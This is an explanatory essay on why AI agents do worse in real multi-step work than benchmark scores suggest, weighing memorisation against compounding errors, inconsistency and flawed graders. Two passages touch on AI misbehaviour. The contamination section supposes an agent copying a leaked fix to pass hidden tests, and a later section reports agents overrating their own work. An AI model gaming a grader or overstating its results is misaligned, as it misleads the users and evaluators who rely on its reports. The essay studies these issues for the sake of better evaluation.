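# Why AI agents are less reliable in real multi-step work than their benchmark scores suggest, and whether memorisation explains it

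## How agents are tested, and what the dispute is about

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps. A person gives it a task and a set of tools, such as a command line and a file editor. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until it finishes or runs out of budget. Businesses use agents to change code, manage databases and carry out longer sequences of tasks. Agents' scores on public tests have risen quickly, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that many agents still fail in practice. One explanation for this gap is that the models have memorised much of the material the tests are drawn from.

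A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, and adds the output to the next prompt. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together.

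### One task from start to finish

Much of the dispute concerns a family of coding tests called SWE-bench. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original, built from the public records of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. GitHub users report bugs or request features by opening an "issue". A contributor can respond with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers then merge or reject. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and selected those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept as tasks the 2,294 cases that installed and ran properly and in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

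One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The report includes the few lines of code that trigger the crash and the error message, which shows that the function used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and a copy of SymPy from before the bug was fixed, and has to find the fault. The average project in SWE-bench has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the average human fix (the "gold patch") changes 33 lines in one or two files.

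*SWE-Master* (2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. At each step, the model receives the history of all earlier actions and their results, then produces a new action, which consists of a short piece of reasoning and a tool call. The tool call navigates the files, edits one of them, or runs a command. The computer returns the result, such as a file's contents or an error log, which is added to the history for the next step. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a maximum number of steps.

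A sensible run on the kernS bug would be short. The agent would search for the function's name, open the file, copy the failing lines from the issue into a small script, and run the script to confirm the crash. It would then edit the function, run the script again and, if the expression came out correctly, submit. Anthropic published a run by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that followed much the same sequence and took 12 steps. Some other tasks took that model more than 100 turns, and on some it ran out of context (the amount of text a model can process at once) before submitting.

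After the agent submits its work, a grader decides whether the result counts as a success. A grader can be a person, another model or, as here, a set of automated tests, which the agent can never access. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. For kernS, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the decisive line, which checks that the function turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the right expression. The other tests passed both before and after the human fix, and they check that the agent hasn't broken the rest of the library. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes, and no one reads its code.

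Jimenez and colleagues also describe a failed attempt to fix a bug in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. According to the issue, Sphinx misformatted a section headed "Other Parameters" when a particular setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the researchers had trained for this kind of work, edited the correct function but made it behave as though the setting were always on, so the patch failed a hidden test that ran Sphinx with the setting off. SWE-Llama wrote its patch in a single reply and could not run any code, but an agent might well have made the same mistake, because a script that only reproduced the reported bug would no longer have shown it.

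A SWE-bench score is usually an agent's pass@1, the share of tasks it solves with one attempt at each. Because pass@1 is an average, it doesn't show how consistently the agent solves any given task. An agent with a pass@1 of 50% might solve the same half of the tasks every time, or it might have an even chance on every task, and the difference matters a great deal to someone who has to rely on the agent.

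Scores also depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness that only retrieved files to 28.3% with a better one. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison on the same subset. They kept the model fixed (GPT-4 Turbo) and replaced the ordinary command line with their own interface, which shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time and rejects edits that contain syntax errors. The share of tasks solved rose from 11% to 18%, although whatever the model had memorised was the same in both conditions. We therefore can't infer anything about memorisation from a gap between two scores until we know that the harnesses match.

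### How SWE-bench Verified became the standard score

Many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue described a function that ignored one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, the agent's code had to give a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read. An agent could hardly pass such a test by skill, but it might if it had already seen the answer, which is part of why flawed tests matter to the dispute about memorisation.

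OpenAI therefore worked with the creators of SWE-bench and 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one of them disqualified the task, a rule that OpenAI accepted would remove some sound tasks. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including other faults, OpenAI discarded 68.3%. From the rest, it selected as many tasks as possible that were rated at more than an hour's work, chose the others at random, and released the resulting 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

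Anthropic gave three reasons why these tests were popular at the time: the tasks came from real projects rather than job interviews or programming contests, there was plenty of room for improvement, and the score covered a whole agent rather than the model alone. Developers of leading models soon reported the score routinely. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) counts SWE-bench among the benchmarks that AI companies love to list when they release a model. He welcomed a fresh run by the benchmark's maintainers because the companies had not produced those numbers themselves.

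Scores on SWE-bench Verified then rose steeply, leaving much less room for improvement. At the benchmark's release, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks with the best harness that OpenAI tried. Claude 3.5 Sonnet later reached 49%. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score was 80.9% by February 2026, when the company stopped reporting its own results. Scores clearly rose, although these figures are not strictly comparable because they come from different harnesses.

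An 80% score covers a narrower range of work than "software engineering". Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reviewed the tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI and found that annotators had estimated that about 90% of them would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain also point out that OpenAI made the test fairer but less like ordinary work by removing vague requests, since real requests are often vague and part of the job is to find out what the other person wants.

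### Contamination and held-out tasks

Everything in SWE-bench, including the answers, was on the public internet before it became a test, and developers train their models on public code. A model's training data may therefore contain the test's tasks or answers, which is called contamination. OpenAI warned of contamination when it released SWE-bench Verified, and Brand and Denain rate the risk as high, partly because half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI later compared contamination to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never had them.

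Contamination of the training data, though, does not show that the model can reproduce the leaked material, let alone that it drew on it during a particular run. An agent can also find a leaked answer without remembering it. A repository's stored history can include later versions of the code that contain the human fix, and an agent with internet access could look the fix up. Epoch AI therefore cuts off the network in its own runs and deletes all history after the date of the issue, as its *SWE-bench Verified* documents. Copying the fix from either place would be cheating and would inflate the agent's score, but it would not involve memorisation.

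To measure how much contamination matters, researchers need held-out tasks, which the model cannot have seen because they were kept private or created after its training. Jimenez and colleagues designed their method so that it could keep turning new GitHub issues into tasks. In 2023 they compared results on tasks from before and after the start of that year. Claude 2, given the files that needed editing, solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and most of the other models also showed little difference. GPT-4 was an exception, solving 1.96% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones, but they tested it on only a quarter of the tasks. Yang and colleagues likewise found no correlation between an issue's age and their agent's success. These results are some evidence that early scores did not depend on memorised fixes, but those systems solved too few tasks for us to conclude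 much about models that solve four in five.

### Two claims that can come apart

People who doubt the scores tend to claim both that the scores overstate how well agents perform in real multi-step work and that memorised training data is the reason. Memorisation here can mean that the model recalls particular answers, is familiar with the projects in the test, or applies patterns that work only on problems like those in its training. Each claim can be true without the other, but it is easy to infer the second from the first because memorisation would produce overstated scores.

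An agent that has not memorised any test could still do worse in real work than its benchmark score suggests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches that had passed the automated grader, and reported that the maintainers would not have merged many of them. An agent can produce such a patch without memorisation, by working out its own fix that passes every hidden test but that the maintainers would reject.

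Memorisation can also be real but have little effect on a benchmark score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can recite the fixes for 50 of the 500 tasks, but would have solved 40 of those 50 anyway. Memorisation then adds 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points, to its score. If the model scores 80% on the benchmark and 50% on an employer's tasks, memorisation accounts for 2 points of the 30-point gap, and something else must account for the other 28. If it does equally well on both, there is no gap to explain, even if it has demonstrably memorised some of the answers.

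There are four other possible explanations for the gap. Errors may accumulate, since an agent changes files and data as it works and builds later steps on earlier mistakes. Agents may be inconsistent, solving a task one day and failing the same task the next. Graders may measure the wrong thing, as METR's reviews suggest. And the tests may leave out conditions that cause trouble in practice, such as the timeouts, rate limits, partial responses and changed data formats that *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists as absent from controlled benchmarks.

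Comparing benchmark scores with results at work can show that a gap exists, but not that memorisation causes it, because a company's private tasks differ from SWE-bench in many ways besides being unseen. They may be longer, with vaguer requests, less dependable tools and more demanding reviewers. To isolate memorisation, a researcher has to compare tasks the model could have seen with equally difficult tasks it could not have seen, using the same harness and grading standard. This comparison is harder to arrange, mainly because no one has a simple way to establish that two sets of tasks are equally difficult.

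## How agents perform in workplaces and in tests built from real work

Researchers have tried to measure the gap by building tests from paid work, such as freelance design, sales administration and financial analysis. Agents usually score much lower on these tests than on SWE-bench Verified. However, a low score on a new, harder test does not show that scores on an older test were inflated.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, solved 82% of Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 command-line tasks, when running the model GPT-5.5. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) report that the same agent fully passed only 23.3% of the 105 tasks in their own benchmark that an agent can attempt from a command line. They built that benchmark from projects that had taken experts days or weeks, and they describe the tasks as substantially harder. Even an agent that had memorised nothing would do worse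 on them, so the drop of nearly 59 points does not measure how much Terminal-Bench overstated the agent's ability.

Terminal-Bench has become harder too. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a page that also lists results for other benchmarks, gives a best score of 64.8% on the later Terminal-Bench 4.0, achieved by Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than GPT-5.5. This lower score doesn't show that models have got worse or that the earlier 82% was wrong.

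A test that every agent passes is useless for ranking them, so benchmark builders look for tasks that agents still fail, and replace tests as scores approach the maximum. Because of this selection effect, scores on the newest tests will tend to be low however good agents become.

To show that a score overstates an agent's ability, a researcher needs either matched sets of tasks or two measurements of the same work, as in METR's maintainer reviews. Most studies of realistic work have neither, so they show how often agents succeed at a certain kind of work but give much less evidence about why agents fail at the rest.

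### Simulated companies

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), one of the first tests of agents on office work, simulated a small software firm in which the agent had to browse internal websites, write code, run programs and message colleagues. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which reuses this setting, describes the firm's services as a project tracker, a code repository, a chat system and a file store, all filled with data in advance. Language models played the other employees. A script graded each task at several checkpoints and gave partial credit for unfinished work.

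The best agent completed 30% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues concluded that agents could handle a good portion of the simpler tasks but could not yet do long and difficult ones. The 30% figure doesn't show why agents failed. An agent might have failed because the task was long, or because it handled the software badly or misunderstood a colleague.

*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) is more informative about causes because it tested agents in two settings. The tasks involve customer relationship management, or keeping and using a company's records of its customers and sales. Leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time in the single-turn setting, where they received the request in one message, but about 35% of the time in the multi-turn setting, where they had to obtain information over the course of a conversation.

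Recalled answers probably do not explain this 23-point fall, because a model that had memorised a company's records or the answers to the tasks would have had that advantage in both settings. Models may, however, have seen many more complete requests than half-finished conversations in training, and learned patterns that fit only complete requests. The result does not rule this out, but it does show that agents can lose a large part of their score when given the same kind of work in a less convenient form.

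Agents also did well on single-turn "workflow execution" tasks, in which they carried out a business process, and the best exceeded 83%. But they showed little awareness of which information was confidential. Prompting them to be careful improved this but often made them worse at the task itself, a trade-off that a coding benchmark with hidden tests would not reveal.

These results are old, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The difference between a complete request and one the agent has to piece together still matters for the newer tests.

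### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a benchmark from projects that freelancers had been paid to complete. According to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard page of Scale AI, one of the benchmark's two developers, the researchers gathered 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and was worth $200, but some were much larger, which raised the average time to 28.9 hours.

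In one project, a client wanted a new version of her engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one. The agent received a photograph and a table of measurements, and had to produce a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. To grade a project like this, three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects the agent completes to this standard.

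At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model.)

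The increase is large, but both the models and the test setup changed. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, supplied more than 30 professional applications, and raised the budget to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Better models presumably account for much of the increase, but we can't tell how much without running the old models in the new setup.

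Early failures were often basic. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed projects had poor-quality work, including drawings and models that looked like a child's, and 35.7% had incomplete deliverables. Some agents submitted corrupt or empty files. Others submitted inconsistent work, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Later work is better but still tends to fall short on close inspection. Fable 5's ring was much closer to the freelancer's than earlier attempts were, but the Center for AI Safety judged it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

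Leaderboard scores come from 230 private projects, which makes it harder for a model to score well by recalling answers. But the low scores are not evidence that models recall answers elsewhere, and the ten public projects are too few and too varied to serve as a matched comparison set.

The Center for AI Safety did, however, measure the same work twice. Since human grading is slow and expensive, it built an automated judge, an agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. It adjusted the judge until its verdicts matched the human acceptance rate of about 3% for four earlier models. When it applied the judge to two newer models, the scores came apart:

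| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

We know that a score was inflated here because the evaluators and the judge assessed the same models on the same projects. Memorisation cannot explain the difference, because both graded the same work, including anything the models had remembered. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge could go wrong. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive one made with an image generator. Its 3D model of the room was malformed and had no surface textures, but a judge could see this only by opening the model in the right software.

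Other automated graders may not inflate scores by a factor of two or three. SWE-bench, for example, checks an agent's code very differently, by running it against hidden tests. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it would still be useful for tracking progress, but its absolute scores would have badly misled an organisation that relied on them. The error appeared only with better models, whose work was more likely to look acceptable at first glance.

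On the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate did not fall as the human working time rose, which suggests that the type of work matters more than its length across such a varied set of projects. Models could not do some work that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Human hours are only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent must take, so this result does not rule out that errors accumulate over many steps.

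### Office work with thousands of files

Office workers often have to find the files they need, whereas freelancers usually receive them with the brief. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a benchmark built around the difficulty of finding those files. The company, which compares AI models, had experts in data science, product management and corporate strategy write four projects that each run for several weeks. The projects contain 91 tasks, such as preparing a financial model or a board presentation. The material includes more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other.

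Each task has a list of pass-or-fail checks on whether the agent followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Artificial Analysis also compares pairs of submissions on their analysis and presentation. It combines the check results and the comparisons into an Elo rating, a relative score like those used to rank chess players.

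When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating but passed every check on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. The 3% figure depends on a severe standard. On a hypothetical task with 20 checks, an agent with a 90% chance of passing each one independently would pass all of them only about 12% of the time. The launch article does not give a score for human professionals, who would presumably miss some checks as well.

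For each check, Artificial Analysis worked out the smallest set of files that a model had to read to pass it. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that required only the instructions, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Having to gather information from several files therefore seems to make the work harder, although these checks may be harder for other reasons too. It can't explain all the failures, because the same models failed nearly half of the checks that required only the instructions.

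Weaker models often missed relevant files, produced unusable documents or submitted nothing. Stronger models finished the task more often but overlooked some of its requirements. A manager might find the second kind of failure worse, because it is harder to notice that a polished report ignores an important email than that a report is missing.

Models also differed in how often they checked their work. Fable 5 looked at its rendered output about 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 about 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did and often submitted files it had never viewed. The two Claude models also had the best ratings for presentation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that working habits are one cause of poor results. Developers could change those habits without giving a model new knowledge.

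The benchmark is still easier than a real project in one respect, because the agent does not build on its own earlier submissions. A mistake in the first week therefore cannot affect its work in the third. Artificial Analysis keeps the 91 tasks and their files private, which protects the score from contamination. But as with the Remote Labor Index, there is no matching public set of tasks for comparison.

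Newer models have since taken the lead. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with an Elo rating of 1811, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Elo ratings only compare models with one another, so they do not measure how far the 3% figure has risen.

### Assignments from 55 fields

*Agents' Last Exam*, led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers a much wider range of work, with tasks from 55 fields, including law, engineering, medicine and visual effects. More than 250 specialists helped develop it, submitting projects they had already completed. Engineers then turned each project into a task that a computer could run and grade, and a committee of experts reviewed the result.

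A computer grades the tasks, so it must be able to check their outputs. Sun and colleagues rejected open-ended requests such as "Design an RPG game with monsters" because there is no objective way to decide whether the agent has succeeded. They preferred to have the agent reproduce an existing game in a particular program, so that a script could compare the maps, characters and events with the original. The agent works on a virtual machine with the input files and necessary software, and cannot see the reference answer.

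Many of the graders apply a minimum condition before they measure quality. If the agent programs a cutting machine, for example, the grader may first check that the tool will not collide with anything. If it would, the agent scores zero, however accurate the finished surface would have been. A workshop would judge the program in a similar way, but this means an agent can do a lot of competent work and still score zero.

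Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three tiers. Codex with GPT-5.5 had the best overall result in their June 2026 comparison and fully passed 24.0% of the tasks:

| Tier | Tasks | Fully passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

On the easiest tier, the agent earned nearly two thirds of the available credit but completed little more than a third of the tasks. It often got tasks partly right, which may be good enough for a first draft but not for a finished product. Its zero pass rate on the hardest tier is partly a consequence of how Sun and colleagues chose the tasks. To leave room for future progress, they reserved that tier for tasks on which most agents earn some partial credit but fully pass none.

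They also examined why Claude Opus 4.7 failed when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. About three quarters of the failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, so the researchers concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents that did not know the standard software for a job tended to write a quick script instead. About a third of the public tasks were designed mainly for programs with a graphical interface, but agents rarely used one.

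If Sun and colleagues are right, these agents failed because they had learned too little about specialist work. That explanation is compatible with memorisation, since the agents may still have learned a great deal about popular code. Scores varied widely by field. Averaged over several harnesses, the scores of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, and lowest in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers currently train models on far more tool-use tasks in fields close to coding than in other professions.

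That would support a modest version of the memorisation argument, in which agents do better in fields where they had more training data. But the comparison between fields can't establish this, because the education tasks may have been harder. It is also odd that agriculture ranks near the top, unless its tasks are mostly data analysis.

Scores have risen since. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first on a revised set of 122 public tasks, with 45.9% fully passed, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4%. Because the task set changed, the rise from 24.0% is not a precise measure of progress. Some of the rise may also come from contamination, since the tasks are public and the developers of later models may have trained on them.

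The benchmark's design makes it possible to test whether exposure to the tasks has raised newer models' scores. Sun and colleagues collected 1,490 tasks but published only 150, which they report are representative of the whole collection. If a newer model did much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, that would be good evidence that exposure had raised its score, whereas equal performance on both would mean the improvement was probably real. This is close to the matched comparison that the dispute over memorisation requires, because the same people collected both sets in the same way.

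### Requests from people who use agents

The tests described so far all draw on work that people had done or that experts had written. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from logs of what people typed into OpenClaw, a popular agent that can edit files, run commands and call other tools for a user.

The researchers had 76,155 sessions in which the agent used tools. Removing noise and repeated attempts at the same task left 40,713, a quality screen cut these to 6,995, and further selection and review left 281 tasks. They sampled requests so that common kinds of work remained common, rebuilt the files and software that each user had been working with, and wrote a program to check the result. The best of 14 models solved 65.8% of the tasks.

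This score is far higher than those on the Remote Labor Index or AA-Briefcase, likely in part because Lv and colleagues sampled tasks by how often users requested that kind of work and did not look for the limits of what agents could do. Unlike results from the newest benchmarks, theirs suggests that agents can complete most of what people ask of them, at least when success is easy to check. A failure rate of about one in three would still be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to leave an agent unsupervised.

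The true rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. Lv and colleagues probably made the benchmark easier than the original sessions by rewriting each request as a complete instruction, which removed much of the vagueness, and by excluding tasks that required subjective judgement. But they also stopped each run after ten minutes, and an agent with more time might have solved more tasks.

They then compared the mix of tasks in their logs with the mix in each benchmark, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The divergence was 0.146 for their own benchmark, 0.615 for SWE-bench and 0.905 for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Because a benchmark built from these logs would resemble them, they repeated the comparison with 11,638 later sessions that they had not used, and the order at the top did not change.

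The requests were also worded differently. In RealClawBench, 38.4% of the instructions name an existing folder, project or other workspace, compared with 16.0% in SWE-bench. Explicit constraints, such as a file format or something the agent must not do, appear in 91.8% of RealClawBench instructions and 42.3% of those in SWE-bench. These figures are rough because they come from searching the text for certain patterns. The RealClawBench requests also come only from users of one agent, OpenClaw, and a professional software team might make requests much more like those in SWE-bench. Still, the figures make it plausible that a model could be good at fixing bugs in well-known Python projects but less good at what OpenClaw's users want. That gap could come from narrow training or from ordinary differences in difficulty.

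### What the tests leave out

Even the more realistic tests simplify the work they imitate. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them for Epoch AI: the Remote Labor Index, OpenAI's GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on these benchmarks rise. But they argue that a high score would not show that an agent could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

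Unstated requirements are one of the things lost when real work is turned into a test. Someone who asks a colleague for "the usual sales report" expects that person to know which regions to include and who will read it. Lv and colleagues had to add this kind of context when they rewrote their users' requests, since a program can't grade a task fairly if the instructions omit something essential. AA-Briefcase keeps some of the difficulty by hiding requirements in emails and other files, and overlooked requirements are the most common failure among the stronger models it tests. An agent can still find those requirements in the files, though, while in an office a manager may never have written them down.

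Information at work also goes out of date. AA-Briefcase includes contradictory sources, so an agent must decide which to trust, but its collection of files stays fixed. A live website can change its layout, stop responding or show a different price on the second visit. Researchers usually remove this variation so that every agent faces the same test. Xu and colleagues ran their own copies of office services for their simulated company, and Lv and colleagues either replaced private services with prepared substitutes or dropped the tasks that needed them. Such tests will miss many of the timeouts and changed data formats that *ReliabilityBench* lists.

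Other people are even harder to reproduce in a test. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with a client, although a human freelancer would often ask a question or send a draft before finishing. A survey in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives some idea of how much this leaves out. The professionals surveyed said they spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs, and the rest on things like meetings, messages, administration and learning. An agent that mastered every core task might still struggle to do the job, because people often learn from those meetings and messages what they are supposed to do.

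Real conditions can also be easier than a benchmark, because people who use agents at work can answer questions, reject bad drafts and step in before a mistake spreads. Agents in the Remote Labor Index tended to be too optimistic about their own work, and they produced better results when the Center for AI Safety added a separate agent that reviewed the work and made them revise it. A human reviewer who knew what the client wanted could presumably help more. An agent that fails a task on its own may still be useful to someone who checks its work, as long as checking takes less time than doing the task by hand.

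## Whether agents succeed every time on the same task

How closely a person has to check an agent's work depends partly on whether the agent gets the same result each time. A pass@1 score is an average over many different tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent that prepared an invoice correctly on Monday will do so again on Tuesday.

Researchers therefore run an agent several times on an identical task and count its successes in two ways. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Pass^k is the share that it solves in all k attempts. If the agent has a fixed chance p of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

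- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. With a single attempt, both equal p, but the difference between them grows quickly with more attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task is almost certain to solve it at least once in eight attempts, but has only a 43% chance of solving it all eight times.

Researchers cannot observe p directly, so they estimate both measures from the runs they have. Suppose an agent solves a task in 3 of 5 runs. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, three contain only successes and one contains only failures, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10 and the estimate of pass@2 is 9/10. In general, with c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k) and the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

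Pass@k suits work that is easy to check. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent five times and keep whichever version passes. Yao, Shinn and colleagues brought pass^k to agent testing in *tau-bench* (2024), where the agent handles customer-service requests under a company's written policy. Pass@k doesn't suit this work because a company can't issue the same refund several times and keep the best attempt. The grader compares the database's final state with the correct one.

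### Three attempts at everyday tasks

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks of the kind people give to personal assistants. They began with about 10.5 million requests that users had agreed to share for research, grouped similar ones automatically, and had developers build tasks around the common kinds. Each task comes with a realistic set of emails, spreadsheets, chat logs and receipts, some of them out of date. The median task has 188 files. Two people checked each set of files, and two senior reviewers had to accept the finished task.

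In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four friends. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but according to an email it has closed for a private party. Another has a free table, but at its more distant branch. One guest can't eat shellfish and another can't eat sesame. The agent must write a short note that recommends one place, rules out the restaurants that almost fit, and lists the files it used to decide on budget and timing.

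Koc and colleagues ran the models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, which control how much a model works through before it acts. They made three attempts at every combination, except that one model did not run in one harness, for a total of 53,100 runs, all from November 2026.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score. It passed 62.5% of single attempts, succeeded at least once in three attempts 75.1% of the time, and succeeded in all three 48.8% of the time. If it had had the same 62.5% chance on every task, the formulas above would give 1 − 0.375³ = 94.7% for at least one success and 0.625³ = 24.4% for three. The actual figures are much closer together, so some tasks must be far easier for Astra than others. The three published rates also determine how often it succeeded exactly once or twice:

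| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If every task had a 62.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| 0 | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Astra therefore succeeded every time on about half of the combinations of task, harness and effort level, sometimes on about a quarter, and never on about a quarter. The same model can be dependable on a task in one harness and not in another. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts at the restaurant task in the Codex harness because it did not name all the required files, but it failed only one of nine in OpenClaw for that reason.

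Three attempts are also too few to show that an agent will always succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 73% chance of passing three in a row, so the "every time" group must include tasks that Astra would fail on a later attempt.

### What this means for a user

If Astra failed on the same tasks every time, a user could learn which ones and do them by hand. Failures that change from one run to the next are much harder to plan for. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of New York City's chatbot for advising businesses, which gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

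Astra falls between these extremes. Based on the table, if it passes a task once, it has an 86% chance of passing the same task again, so about one repeat in seven still fails. If it fails a task, a second attempt succeeds only 23% of the time. To identify the unreliable quarter of tasks, a user would have to run each task several times and check every result, which could take longer than doing the work.

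The 62.5% figure is still right for single attempts, so someone who gives Astra a hundred such tasks, once each, should expect about 62 to pass. But it overstates the share of tasks they can safely hand over, because only 48.8% passed three times in a row, and that share would fall further with more attempts.

Overall benchmark scores hide this problem because the variation mostly cancels out across tasks. When Koc and colleagues compared the three rounds of attempts, the median standard deviation of a configuration's overall score was only about 2 points. Astra's score in the Hermes harness varied by just 0.3 points. Astra passed 64.7% of attempts there, but it passed only 51.3% of tasks all three times. A developer who reran the whole benchmark would see almost the same score and might conclude that the agent was stable, although many individual results had changed.

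The choice of harness mattered little on average, with harness means between 42.9% and 45.2%, but it greatly affected how consistently Astra worked. Astra's pass@1 was about 9 points higher in Codex than in Claude Code (64.7% against 55.4%), and its pass^3 was 17 points higher (54.7% against 37.7%).

### How much of the variation comes from the grader

Code tests grade ten of the ShellBench tasks, and an automated judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades the other 90. GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the models in the comparison. The judge opens the files the agent created or changed and checks the work against a list of requirements, one at a time. A typical task has seven or eight requirements, and the agent has to meet all of them.

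To check the judge, Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of the same criteria without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 89.9% of the 278 decisions that had a human verdict. But people did not grade whole submissions, and one wrong verdict on a criterion can turn a submission's pass into a fail. Koc and colleagues also had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

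Some of Astra's apparent inconsistency may therefore come from the judge's errors. If Astra does equally good work three times and the judge wrongly fails it once, the task moves from the "every time" group to the "sometimes" group. The true share of unreliable tasks is probably below 26%, but the check on 40 submissions is too small to estimate how far below.

Strict grading also accounts for some of the failures. Across all the models, 522 of 531 attempts at the restaurant task chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because the note didn't name every required source. The user had asked for those sources, so this is a real failure, but most people would mind it less than arriving at a closed restaurant. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and using stale information, Astra's pass@1 rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. They did not publish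 a new pass^3, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from such small omissions.

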